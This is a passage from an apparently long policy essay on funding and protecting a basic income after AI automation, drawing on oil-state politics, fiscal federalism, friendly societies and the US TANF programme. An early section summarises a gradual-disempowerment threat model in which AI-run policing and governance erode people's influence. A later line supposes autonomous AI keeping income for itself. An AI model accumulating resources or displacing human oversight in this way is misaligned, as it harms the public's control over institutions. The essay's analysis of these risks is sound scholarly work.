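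They add that competition between countries could push even a well-meaning government to cut payments. Suppose two rival countries with equal-sized economies could each grow by 10% a year if they reinvested everything their machines earned. If one spent a third of those earnings on its people and grew by 6.7% instead, its economy would be just over half the size of its rival's after 20 years. Small countries have often survived beside large ones through alliances and trade, though, so slower growth would not necessarily force it to cut the payments.

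*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a wider process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, without AI suddenly seizing power. Governments rely on people as taxpayers, but also as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and policing would remove that check and could stop protests before they spread. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and apply laws, and would have less to lose by taking people's rights away.

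Redistribution could make this worse. If the government taxed AI companies and supported everyone else, people would depend on the government instead of on the owners of the machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue that in this case "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans".

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that some people will still own capital and earn large incomes from it after wages disappear. This is a good reply to the claim that humans as a whole would lose economic power, but it doesn't apply to people who own no capital. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, and calls it a tail risk (unlikely but very damaging).

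### What happened in oil states

Some governments already run mostly on money that their people did not earn. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a country whose government receives large payments from abroad, typically for oil. Such a government can spend without taxing its citizens, so it can buy off some opponents and pay to suppress others. Later writers summed up this argument as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American Revolution's slogan.

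Drago and Laine compare a future state that lives on AI revenue with these countries. One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite the country's estimated $24 trillion in minerals. But unmined minerals bring in no income, and decades of war would have kept Congo poor under almost any tax system. By their figures, resources provide about a third of government revenue in Congo and about 30% in Norway, so that share can't explain why the two countries treat their people so differently.

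*Position*, the paper in favour of token taxes, exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither was a democracy. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

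Fear of revolt may explain Oman's generosity. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that rulers of oil states use welfare to win people over when rebels threaten the whole system. Oman's monarchy faced a left-wing rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar in the 1960s and 1970s. Ordinary Omanis therefore had some leverage even though the government did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make revolts hopeless.

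In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude that sharing a little of a country's oil wealth can trigger political violence, while sharing much of it can prevent violence. They also find that payments made directly to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments.

Researchers disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no such effect. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data and also found no such effect before the 1970s. But after 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold.

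Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until about 1970 a few foreign companies kept most of them, and then governments nationalised the oil or negotiated better contracts. A heavy capital tax or a large public fund would likewise give governments much more of the profits from AI. Policies that share the income from AI could therefore create the conditions in which oil seems to have helped dictators.

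But the effect may not be general. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find it almost entirely among the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they attribute it to survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic, and so did Indonesia. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, though the link varied a lot between regions and political systems.

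These studies are mostly about why dictatorships last, but people in rich democracies would want to know whether a windfall can destroy a democracy. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that a huge oil discovery in Guyana has not transformed politics there as the theory predicts. Production began only in 2019, so the effects may still come.

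Norway is the best counterexample. It has put its oil money into a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and remains one of the world's strongest democracies. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, warns that other countries may struggle to copy it. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press.

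Today's rich democracies share many of Norway's advantages, so Norway is a better guide for them than Congo. But most of Norway's public revenue still comes from outside the oil industry, and its economy needs workers. No oil state yet shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody, since even the harshest has to pay soldiers and engineers.

### Critics who want more than a payment

Ava Liu, a researcher at Harvard Law School, objects that a UBI compensates people for decisions they had no say in. In *Beyond Redistribution*, she points out that managers chose to automate Amazon's warehouses and to make shoppers scan their own groceries, though the technology required neither. If the government promises to support everyone who loses a job, companies may automate more aggressively. Liu would rather give workers influence over the technology through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide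 bargaining.

A UBI does not change how much a company gains from replacing a worker, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model showed. But it could weaken political resistance to layoffs, because a government could answer protests by pointing to the payment. Liu's remedies also have a time limit, because a union can bargain over automation only while the employer still needs its members. Workers would have to win seats on boards or shares in companies before the employer stops needing them.

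The same limit applies to the claim that a basic income frees people from bad employers. A basic income would let a cleaner with a bullying manager quit, and as long as cleaners are hard to replace, that gives the manager a reason to treat her better. Once a robot can do the cleaning, her threat to leave no longer gives the manager that reason.

The economist Noreena Hertz describes the technology leaders' plans as "socialism from above", in which they keep the chips, models and platforms while everyone else receives an allowance. She doubts they will give up much of their wealth once it is secure. Her criticism fits Altman's older proposal for an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% a year. His newer idea of giving the public 5% of AI companies' shares would also leave other owners in control.

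Anarchists worry more about the government. An essay from C4SS, an anarchist think tank, calls it "a grave error" to leave a basic income to a centralised state, because states tend to absorb radical movements and make them harmless. Its example is American trade unions in the 1930s, which won official recognition but became part of a system that suited many employers. The essay proposes funding a basic income by charging private owners for the use of land and other common resources, and having cooperative institutions run it. But landowners are unlikely to pay such charges voluntarily, and a body that could force them to would look a lot like a state.

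Libertarians have a similar fear. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek quoted Leon Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation". A government that was everyone's only source of income would have the same hold over its critics. Yet Hayek supported a guaranteed minimum income, and Friedman designed his negative income tax partly to free poor people from interfering officials. Both the fear and the hope are reasonable, since a UBI would reduce people's dependence on benefits officials but increase their dependence on the legislature.

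### Do people need to work to keep their benefits?

The obvious objection to Drago and Laine's argument is that pensioners mostly don't work, yet rich countries have paid them for generations, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people protect pensions because they expect to need them.

This is strong evidence that voters without jobs can defend a payment, but it comes from countries where most families still include someone who works. Voters' ability to defend a payment also depends on who controls the money. After 2010, Greece cut pensions repeatedly under agreements with its foreign lenders, and Greek pensioners could vote out their own government but not the lenders. People in a country without AI companies could face the same problem. Hertz proposes supporting such countries through an international fund, paid for by a levy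 on the largest AI and cloud companies, but voters there would have no control over the governments that had to enforce the levy.

Payments that reach everyone may also be safer from cuts because the middle class defends them. In 1996 the US Congress ended the guarantee of cash support for poor families with children, while Social Security, which covers nearly all retired workers, has survived with smaller changes. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in 1998 that countries with universal benefits reduce inequality more than countries that target the poor, because voters accept larger budgets for universal benefits. Later research found that this link had weakened. A payment to everyone can also shrink, as Alaska's dividend has.

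Courts can protect people who have little political influence, but only if the law gives them a right to the money. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the state must guarantee everyone enough to live on. In 2019 it struck down penalties that cut the standard benefit by more than 30% for unemployed people who broke the rules.

American pensioners have weaker protection. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into Social Security for 19 years and then lost his pension when the government deported him for having been a Communist in the 1930s. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1960, ruling that contributors do not own their future benefits. Congress could therefore use the pension to punish people for their politics.

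A UBI would give officials fewer ways to do harm than means-tested benefits do. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The system often spread a person's yearly earnings evenly across the tax year, which starts in July. If someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then was out of work and claimed benefits until June, they appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. The government unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. A UBI could not produce this error, because the amount does not depend on earnings.

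Officials would still decide who counts as a member of society. Kuwait, an oil state that supports its citizens generously, has stripped tens of thousands of people of citizenship since 2024, when the emir suspended parliament. A government that paid everyone through a single digital system could also add conditions later, such as a clean criminal record, without creating a new office to enforce them.

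### Which safeguards would help?

| Safeguard | What it protects against | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement in law | Officials who withhold payments, and gradual cuts | The government changes the law or ignores the courts |
| Independently governed fund | Politicians who spend the savings or use them to reward allies | The legislature still controls the payout |
| Dispersed ownership | A government or a few owners controlling all the wealth | The government seizes the shares, or managers pay no dividends |
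| Several sources of support | One payer cutting off a person's whole income | All the sources rely on the same money |

Drago and Laine suggest writing a duty to meet people's basic needs into the constitution. The wording would matter, because a right to "support" would let a government pay very little, while payments set at a fixed share of national income would rise with the economy and could not shrink through inflation. A constitution is hard to change, so a payment that turned out to be too large would also be hard to correct.

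Alaskans found that an independent board can protect a fund's investments without protecting the payout. Drago and Laine would require a public fund to distribute a set percentage directly to citizens, which would remove the yearly vote on the amount. This would address Liu's objection only if the public also gained a say in how companies used the technology.

If people own shares themselves, the government has less power over them. The American constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, so a shareholder has stronger protection than Nestor had. Voting shares would also answer part of the left's criticism, although millions of small shareholders would need to organise to outvote a founder. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Growiec and colleagues explain that income autonomous AI kept for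 itself would be lost to the population, just like profits that go abroad.

Having several sources of support would limit the harm any one payer could do. Suppose a person receives $6,000 a year from the national government, $3,000 from shares and $3,000 from a local or mutual fund. If the national government halves its payment, the person loses $3,000, compared with $6,000 if the whole $12,000 had come from the government. But if the national government also funds the local payment, it can cut both.

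Wages are another source of income, and Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that keep people productive for longer instead of systems that replace them. They admit that this can't last forever. Even a few extra years would help, because workers could demand legal rights and shares while their strikes could still hurt employers.

All four safeguards assume that a government obeys the law, or that enough people can make it obey. Automated police and soldiers could make that assumption false. People who live on public payments therefore also need courts and elected representatives to control those forces, and no welfare rule can guarantee that control.

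## Which parts of welfare should be central, and which local?

A local or mutual fund can protect people when the national government cuts their payments, but only if the fund has its own money. A town whose main employers have automated may have very little money. Its officials and charities may still be best placed to judge who needs help and to provide it. Welfare involves four jobs, which different bodies can do.

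| Job | Reasons to do it nationally | Reasons to do it locally |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Rich places support poor ones, and moving to the next town doesn't avoid the tax | People watch spending more closely when they pay for it |
| Setting entitlements | Equal rights, and no competition to pay the least | Needs and prices differ between places |
| Choosing recipients | Consistent decisions, free of local grudges | Officials know the person |
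| Delivering help | Sending payments is cheap on a large scale | Care needs someone nearby |

Countries differ widely in how much tax they collect below the national level. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) reports that provinces, states and local governments collected 55% of tax revenue in Canada in 2019 and 47% in the United States. The average across OECD countries was about 20%.

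### What local people know

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), a critique of central economic planning, makes a classic argument for local decisions. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle. A central authority can't get this knowledge from statistics, because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter.

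Welfare depends on similar knowledge. A national database may list two 80-year-olds who live alone on the same pension, while a local nurse knows that one has a daughter who visits every day and the other has stopped cooking. A national agency could now use AI to interview every claimant at length and record far more than a form does, but it would still miss whatever people prefer not to tell the government.

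Local knowledge has limits too. Hayek accepted that the "man on the spot" also needs information about the rest of the economy, and thought that prices supply it. But a town council has no price from which it could learn that $10,000 spent on home care would do more good in the next town.

### Two districts that want different things

The economist Wallace Oates showed in his 1972 decentralisation theorem that, under two conditions, letting each local government choose how much of a service to provide is at least as good as having a national government provide the same amount everywhere. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016) restates these conditions. The service must have no spillovers, meaning effects on people in other districts, and a national agency must have no cost advantage from its size. The theorem also assumes that local governments do what their residents want.

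Suppose home care costs $20 an hour in two equally large districts. In the first, many old people live near their children. A typical old person there values the first weekly hour of public care at $30 and each further hour at $1 less than the one before, so the district should stop at ten hours, when another hour is worth only what it costs. In the second, few old people have relatives nearby. The first hour is worth $50 to them and the value falls at the same rate, so the district should provide 30 hours.

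If the national government gives everyone 20 hours, each old person in the first district gets ten hours that are worth less than they cost, and each in the second misses out on ten hours that are worth more than they cost. The gap between value and cost grows from zero to $10 an hour over those ten hours, averaging $5, so the waste is $50 a week per person, or $100 for two people, one from each district. If the districts had wanted 18 and 22 hours, that total would have been only $4.

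Economies of scale can reverse the result. If a national agency could provide care for $17 an hour, it would save $120 a week on the two people's 40 hours, more than the $100 wasted by uniformity.

Spillovers can also lead local governments to reject programmes that are worth more than they cost. Suppose it costs a town $10,000 to retrain a laid-off clerk. The training is worth $15,000, but $6,000 of that goes to other places because many people move away afterwards. The town counts only the remaining $9,000, so it doesn't offer the course. If the national government provides a matching grant of 67 cents for each dollar the town spends, the town pays only about $6,000, which is less than its $9,000 benefit, and the course goes ahead.

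One objection to the theorem is that a national government could provide ten hours in one district and 30 in the other. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, replies that national governments rarely know what each place wants, and that voters press for equal treatment. This reply is weaker when a rule can use a fact that is easy to measure. American law, for example, allows unemployment benefit to last longer in states with high unemployment. A national programme can therefore adapt to a local jobs crisis, but it can't easily adapt to how many residents have daughters living nearby.

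### Rules that people set for themselves

Under the principle of subsidiarity, a higher authority should act only when lower ones can't do the job well enough. Pope Pius XI set it out in 1931 to defend smaller associations against the state, and the European Union later adopted it. Oates quotes the Maastricht Treaty, which allows the Community to act "only and insofar as" member states can't sufficiently achieve the goal themselves. Agrawal and colleagues consider subsidiarity mainly a legal and political idea that may not settle who should do what. In the home-care example, people could still disagree about whether saving $3 an hour justifies centralising.

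Subsidiarity leaves room for groups that aren't governments. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage shared resources, where whatever one person takes is unavailable to the others. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) describes large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world, which challenge the belief that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. In experiments, people took less from a shared resource once they were allowed to talk to each other.

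Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) set out the features of groups that last: clear membership, rules that suit local conditions and that members can change, monitors who answer to the members, penalties that start small, and cheap ways to settle disputes. These features would also suit mutual aid, in which members support one another from a common fund under their own rules. Members who know each other can tell who is really ill, and may be ashamed to cheat.

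But farmers who share a canal usually all have crops to sell, so they can all keep contributing. Suppose 100 workers each pay $20 a month into a fund that gives $1,000 a month to each of two sick members. If 30 workers lose their jobs to automation and stop paying, the fund takes in $1,400 a month, but giving those 30 the same support would cost $30,000, a gap that good rules can't close.

Local control also lets regions try different policies. Oates quotes James Bryce, who wrote in 1888 that federalism lets people "try experiments which could not safely be tried in a large centralised country". If 20 regions each try a different way of helping laid-off workers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a clear success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The other regions benefit only if someone measures the results properly and they copy what worked.

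Separate systems are also less likely to fail everyone at once. Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people because one agency applied the same faulty method to the whole country. Local agencies would lose this advantage if they all bought the same AI system to assess claims.

### A town that loses a third of its jobs

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults. Of these, 6,000 have jobs that pay $50,000 a year, and 600 are unemployed and receive $10,000 a year from the town. Employers then automate 2,000 of the jobs.

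| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Revenue from a 10% tax on wages | $30 million | $20 million |
| Unemployed people | 600 | 2,600 |
| Cost of supporting them | $6 million | $26 million |
| Left for schools and other services | $24 million | −$6 million |
| Tax rate that keeps services and support unchanged | 10% | 25% |

At 25%, some of the remaining workers would move away. If 500 did and the town's costs stayed the same, the rate would have to rise to almost 29%, which could drive out more. A local tax cut wouldn't revive the town either, because, as Oates points out, people would spend most of the money on things made elsewhere.

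If the town shared its costs with 99 similar towns that had lost no jobs, a 10.1% tax in all 100 would be enough. Pooling risk this way works when only some places suffer losses. If all 100 towns lost a third of their jobs, a shared tax on wages would have to rise to 25% everywhere.

A national government can also tax the gains from automation. Suppose the town's employers save $100 million a year in wages and spend $40 million on machines, so their profits rise by $60 million. A 50% tax on the increase would raise $30 million, the amount the town is short. The town couldn't collect this tax itself if the companies reported their profits elsewhere.

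Pooling gives a council less reason to spend carefully if it expects to be rescued. Support for struggling places can also keep people and businesses where they are less productive. Agrawal and colleagues cite David Albouy's estimate that Canada's transfers between provinces reduce national income by 0.4% a year for this reason. Payments to individuals do less to keep people in such places, because they can take the money with them to a place with more jobs.

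### Places that compete to pay less

Suppose a state pays $10,000 a year to 1,000 poor people and wants to raise the payment to $11,000. If nobody moves, this costs $1 million. If the higher payment attracts 50 people from other states, they cost another $550,000. If the states they left were paying them $10,000 each, those states save $500,000, so the moves add only $50,000 to national spending. But the increase costs the more generous state 55% more than it would have if nobody had moved.

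The fear that poor people will move to places with higher benefits can keep benefits low everywhere. Oates cites a study by Jonah Gelbach, which found that American benefit levels influenced where recipients moved and that states paid less as a result. With a national payment, nobody gets a bigger cheque by moving, and no state can save money by driving poor people out.

Oates made the standard economic case for decentralisation, yet he opposed decentralising support for the poor. In 1982 President Reagan proposed making the states fully responsible for food stamps and for cash aid to poor families. Oates objected in *The New Federalism* (1982) that the states with the most poverty had the least money to relieve it. In 1975 several southern states had more than twice the poverty rate of Massachusetts or Minnesota.

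One argument for local welfare, suggested by Mark Pauly in 1973, is that people may care most about the poor who live near them. If so, places with more generous residents should be free to give more. Oates thought that people also care about poverty in the rest of the country. If both are right, the national government should guarantee a minimum and let local governments add to it.

A national entitlement also gives people with the same needs the same rights wherever they live. A local official may dislike a claimant they know personally, and powerful families may steer help towards their friends, a problem economists call elite capture.

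Economies of scale are a good reason to centralise payments but not care. Payment software that costs $50 million works out at $5,000 per adult in a town of 10,000 adults, but less than 20 cents per adult across the 270 million in the United States. A nurse, however, takes just as long to bathe someone whether she works for a town or the national government.

### National money, personal choices

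Under a UBI, central government provides the funding and sets the rules, and officials have almost no discretion over who qualifies. But recipients decide how to spend the money, so those decisions are more local than if a town council made them.

Hayek's argument about knowledge supports this arrangement. A parent knows whether the family most needs a coat, a car repair or help with the rent, and doesn't have to persuade an official. Lehto extends the argument to suppliers of goods and services in *Poverty Relief as a Rule-Based Discovery Procedure*. He argues that nobody knows in advance what would best help the poor, so welfare policy should leave room for trial and error. If recipients have cash, businesses and charities can try new services and learn from what people choose.

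In a passage that Lehto quotes, Hayek said he supported a minimum income because people in a modern society no longer have "specific claims on the members of the particular small group" they were born into. A sick farmer in a village could turn to relatives, but someone who has moved across the country for work may have nobody nearby to ask.

Hayek's minimum was not a UBI, though. Rallo notes that it was means-tested and required people to be willing to work, so officials would have to judge both their incomes and their efforts. Zwolinski (2019), in *A Hayekian Case for Free Markets and a Basic Income*, argues that Hayek's own principles count against the work condition. On this reading, Hayek wanted above all to prevent some people from dominating others, and an official who can stop someone's benefit has that power over them. Econlib (2014) similarly argues that the real Hayekian case for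 a basic income is that it gives officials less discretion.

Libertarian arguments for redistribution support a safety net more clearly than a large payment. *Atlas Nods* (Hemel and Fleischer, 2017) argues that several kinds of libertarianism can accept limited redistribution to protect the poor, possibly through a UBI. Shaviro (2017) welcomed the reminder that Nozick's libertarianism is not the only kind. But Zwolinski (2011), in *Classical Liberalism and the Basic Income*, expected a basic income justified on these grounds to be much smaller than the left wants. Sharing out most of the profits from AI needs a different argument, such as the claim that AI was built on knowledge held in common.

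### What money can't replace

Cash is less useful to people who can't judge or arrange the help they need. A man with dementia can't compare care agencies. Cash can buy a widower a cleaner but not a friend who will notice when he stops coming to the lunch club. By Hayek's reasoning, someone else on the spot, such as a nurse or a volunteer, should make some of the decisions for them.

Zwolinski also favours a basic income because he considers it less paternalistic than existing welfare programmes. *The Anti-Paternalistic Case for Basic Income* challenges this claim, arguing that providing certain goods directly, such as housing, does more than cash to stop some people from having power over others. If homes are scarce, a tenant with an extra $1,000 a month still has to please her landlord. A secure public tenancy would free her from that, but the council would then be her landlord, so she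 would need legal protection against its officials too.

Thompson (2020), in *Universal basic income as emergency measure and enduring reform*, recommends universal basic services, including housing, food and transport, coordinated democratically at local level. He thinks these could probably deliver many of the benefits claimed for a UBI better than a UBI would. He would use a UBI in a crisis and as a bridge to these services. The town in the example could run the services, but it couldn't pay for them after losing a third of its jobs.

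Cash and community ties can also strengthen each other. Jon Alexander (2022), in *Basic Income: The Foundation Stone of a Citizen Future*, argues that poverty stops people from contributing to society and that a basic income would remove this barrier. Volunteers do need bus fares and free time, but when recipients in Texas and Illinois worked less, they used the largest part of the freed time for leisure. A government that wants more volunteers therefore shouldn't expect a UBI alone to produce them.

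### Three ways to mix central and local welfare

| Design | Who does what | What happens in the town that lost a third of its jobs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National funding, local delivery | The national government pays, and councils choose recipients and provide help | Funding rises if the formula counts unemployed people | Councils may be careless with outside money |
| National floor, local additions | The national government pays a minimum, and places may add to it | People keep the minimum but may lose the addition | Rich places add more |
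| Matched funding for voluntary groups | The national government adds to what groups raise | Donations fall, and so does the matching money | Money follows donors, not need |

When the national government funds local delivery, the grant formula has to measure need as well as tax base. Many countries give more to places with a small tax base. Before the job losses, the town's 10% tax raised $3,000 per adult, about the same as in neighbouring towns. Afterwards it raised $2,000, so a grant that filled the gap would bring in $10 million. That would replace the lost revenue but would not cover the extra $20 million the town needs for unemployed people. Switzerland directs 15% of its transfers to cantons with unusually high spending needs, according to Agrawal and colleagues.

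Matching grants rise automatically when a place spends more. If a national government paid half of the town's support costs, the town would pay $10 million of the extra $20 million. With a fixed grant, it would pay all of it. Until 1996, the US government paid a share of each state's cash aid to poor families, and since then it has paid a fixed sum.

Oates prefers fixed grants for most purposes because local governments then pay for any extra spending themselves. Agrawal and colleagues report evidence that supports this caution from Brazil, where residents benefited more when local governments spent their own tax revenue than when they spent grants. A reasonable compromise would be to give councils a grant for each unemployed resident. Funding would rise in a jobs crisis, but a council couldn't get more money just by spending more.

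A national minimum payment lets local governments add their own payments at less risk. If everyone receives $10,000 and one town adds $1,000, newcomers gain only $1,000 by moving there. If the town later drops the addition, residents keep 91% of their total payment. Local additions also suit expensive cities, where $10,000 buys less.

Matched funding helps groups that know their members well, but it can widen the gap between places. Suppose residents of a rich city give an average of $100 to local charities, and residents of a poor town give $20. If the government adds a dollar to each dollar given, the gap grows from $80 to $160. To bring both places to $120 per person, the government would have to add 20 cents per dollar in the city and $5 per dollar in the town. The town's high rate would invite fraud, because a charity could secretly return a $100 gift and keep $500 of public money. Matching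 volunteers' hours as well as donations would help places where people have more time than money, although hours are harder to check.

### When the gains gather in a few places

Agrawal and colleagues warn that as top earners concentrate in certain places, regions will differ more in how much tax they can raise. They add that local governments can redistribute less when rich and poor people live further apart. AI could strengthen both trends, because a company can serve a whole country from one city.

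Suppose automation reduces wages by $500 million a year in each of nine regions and raises profits by $9 billion a year in a tenth region. A 50% national tax on the extra profits would raise $4.5 billion a year, enough to replace all the lost wages. The nine regions couldn't tax those profits, and the tenth would have little reason to share them.

The losses may also be scattered within each region, with a few accountants out of work in one town and a closed call centre in another. Grants to poor regions would be a poor way to reach these people. As Oates points out, such grants take some money from poor people in rich places and give some to rich people in poor places. A national payment to individuals would reach a laid-off clerk regardless of how well the region is doing.

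A national floor therefore suits this pattern best, provided taxes on profits help fund it. The national government could also give local bodies grants, based on need, to provide care and retraining. A town that has lost a whole industry would need larger grants than one that has lost a few office jobs. Matched funding can help voluntary groups do more, but it should not pay for anything people need to survive, because donations fall when a town gets poorer.

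The region with the profits may resent paying for the others. Oates describes resentment in Italy over transfers from the north to the south, although he thinks similar transfers may have helped hold Canada together. If the profits go to another country, the national government can tax them no more easily than the town could.

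## How well has local and voluntary welfare worked?

In theory, a mutual fund or a town can cope when hardship strikes a few people at a time, but not when it strikes most of them at once. Two centuries of experience mostly support this, and also suggest that results depend heavily on which decisions a national government delegates.

### Friendly societies and lodges

Members of a British friendly society paid a few pence a week into a common fund. In return they got sick pay, the services of the society's doctor and money for a funeral. By 1910, registered societies had about 6.6 million members, most of them working men.

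American fraternal lodges, such as the Odd Fellows and the Moose, did similar work. The historian David Beito, their main champion, estimates in *From Mutual Aid to the Welfare State* (2000) that about 18 million Americans belonged to one in 1920, nearly three in ten adults. Many lodges hired a doctor for all their members at about $2 each per year, roughly a day's wage for a labourer. Medical societies fought this because it held down fees, and some expelled doctors who took lodge contracts.

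Lodges could check claims cheaply because fellow members visited the sick, which kept the patients company and also exposed anyone who was faking. But lodges also protected their funds by selecting their members, commonly requiring a medical examination and turning away people over 45 or 50. The large white orders barred Black people, and many admitted women only to an auxiliary branch.

Groups excluded from other lodges formed their own. In 1942 the Knights and Daughters of Tabor, a Black order, opened a hospital in Mound Bayou, Mississippi, where dues of $8.40 a year covered up to 31 days of care. But every lodge needed regular dues, so people without a steady wage usually weren't members.

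Historians disagree about why these societies declined. Beito argues that public welfare took away much of the reason to join, after regulators and doctors had made the lodges' work harder. This account fits Britain fairly well. The National Insurance Act of 1911 made sickness insurance compulsory for most manual workers. Friendly societies could run the scheme, but they had to compete with commercial insurers that had many salesmen. In 1948 the government took over running it entirely.

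Yet the historian Bentley Gilbert argued that many British societies were in trouble before 1911 because their members were living longer. Suppose a young member is ill for one week a year and an old one for ten. A society with 90 young members and 10 old ones pays for 190 weeks of sickness a year. With 70 young members and 30 old ones, it pays for 370 weeks out of the same dues.

The timing in the United States does not fit Beito's argument well. George and Herbert Emery found in *A Young Man's Benefit* (1999) that the Odd Fellows' sick pay was financially sound but that members wanted it less as they grew older and had savings and working children. The sick pay was in decline before the federal government created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance in 1935, and the United States never introduced national sick pay. Some lodges campaigned for public welfare. The Fraternal Order of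 Eagles, for instance, lobbied for state old-age pensions in the 1920s.

The state probably displaced the British societies, while American sick pay was declining for other reasons. Lodges mostly insured people against illness and death, which affect members one at a time. Few tried to insure against unemployment.

### The Great Depression

By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job. Lodge members who lost their wages fell behind on their dues, and cities lost property tax revenue just as more people asked for relief. In Philadelphia, a committee led by a banker raised millions of dollars for the unemployed. The committee ran out of money in June 1932, and more than 50,000 families lost its support.

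Most states created pensions for poor mothers in the 1910s and 1920s. Lower-Basch (2026) writes in *Thirty Years of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* that these pensions could not meet the need that the Depression created. The federal government lent the states money for relief in 1932 and began giving them grants in 1933.

Under the permanent programme for poor families that followed in 1935, the federal government repaid a third of what each state spent, up to a limit, and the state decided who qualified and how much they got. Southern politicians had insisted on state control because they feared that a national programme would make them support Black mothers. From the late 1940s to the early 1960s, 23 states passed "suitable home" laws, which let officials refuse a mother they judged immoral. Officials often treated Black and unmarried mothers as unsuitable by definition. They knew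 the families personally, which advocates of local control consider an advantage, and many used that knowledge to exclude people. Lawsuits ended the most degrading rules in the 1960s.

### American block grants since 1996

In 1996 Congress replaced that programme with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). Each state gets a fixed sum, called a block grant, that it can spend on broad purposes such as supporting poor children at home, promoting work and encouraging marriage.

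The change to a fixed federal grant gave states a stronger reason to cut cash aid. They used to share any saving with the federal government, but now they can use all of it for something else.

States responded much as this incentive would suggest. Cash aid made up 71% of spending under the programme in 1997 and 22% in the 2024 budget year, according to Lower-Basch. Much of the rest went to other support, such as child care, tax credits for low-paid workers and pre-school classes. But some states used the grant to pay for things they were already funding, which freed money for tax cuts or roads. Others have let grant money accumulate. At the end of the 2024 budget year, states had about $8 billion uncommitted, including $675 million in Tennessee, three and a half times its yearly grant.

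*TANF Is a Vital Resource for People Facing Hardship*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, compares the number of families on cash aid with the number in poverty.

| | Families on cash aid per 100 in poverty, 1995–96 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 101 | 65 |
| Vermont | 80 | 57 |
| New York | 79 | 42 |
| Georgia | 82 | 3 |
| Texas | 47 | 2 |

Nationally, the figure fell from 68 in 1996 to 21 in 2023. It overstates the share of poor families that get help because some recipients are above the poverty line, which is how California's could exceed 100. Without California, the 2023 figure would be about 15.

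States differed before 1996 too, because they already set their own benefit levels. But California's figure was about twice that of Texas then, and it is more than 30 times as high now. The grant formula also based each state's amount on what it had received before, so states that had spent little on poor families still get little. Texas receives $358 a year for each child in poverty, compared with $4,420 in Vermont. Congress has never raised the grants to keep up with prices, so inflation has halved their real value.

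Falling need explains only a small part of the decline in cash aid. In 1995, 84% of eligible families received it, but by 2023 only 22% did. Federal rules encouraged this decline. Congress requires states to keep a certain share of recipients in approved work activities, but lowers the target for states whose caseloads fall, whatever the reason. A state can therefore meet its target by making applicants give up. Around 2008, twenty states required applicants to search for a job before officials would consider their claims.

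The fixed grant also worked badly in a crisis. During the recession that began in December 2007, the number of families on TANF rose by about 16%, while the use of food stamps, which the federal government funds for everyone who qualifies and claims, roughly doubled. The grant also fell short in better times. Kentucky doubled its maximum benefit to $524 a month in 2023, and more families claimed it. In November 2025 the state cut the benefit to $341 because the grant had not grown.

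People who wanted fewer families on welfare can fairly call TANF a success. Employment among single mothers with no more than a high-school education rose by 16 percentage points between 1993 and 2000. But the rise began before the 1996 reform, during a boom and a large expansion of the Earned Income Tax Credit. Lower-Basch, whose organisation campaigns against poverty, says no credible study attributes most of the rise to TANF. Child poverty has also fallen, mainly because other parts of the safety net grew. Parents with no earnings have much less support than they did in 1996.

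TANF is an imperfect test of state control, because Congress limited how generous states could be but set no minimum. Still, under the same federal law, California kept supporting many of its poor families while Texas supported almost none.

### Who counts as poor in a village?

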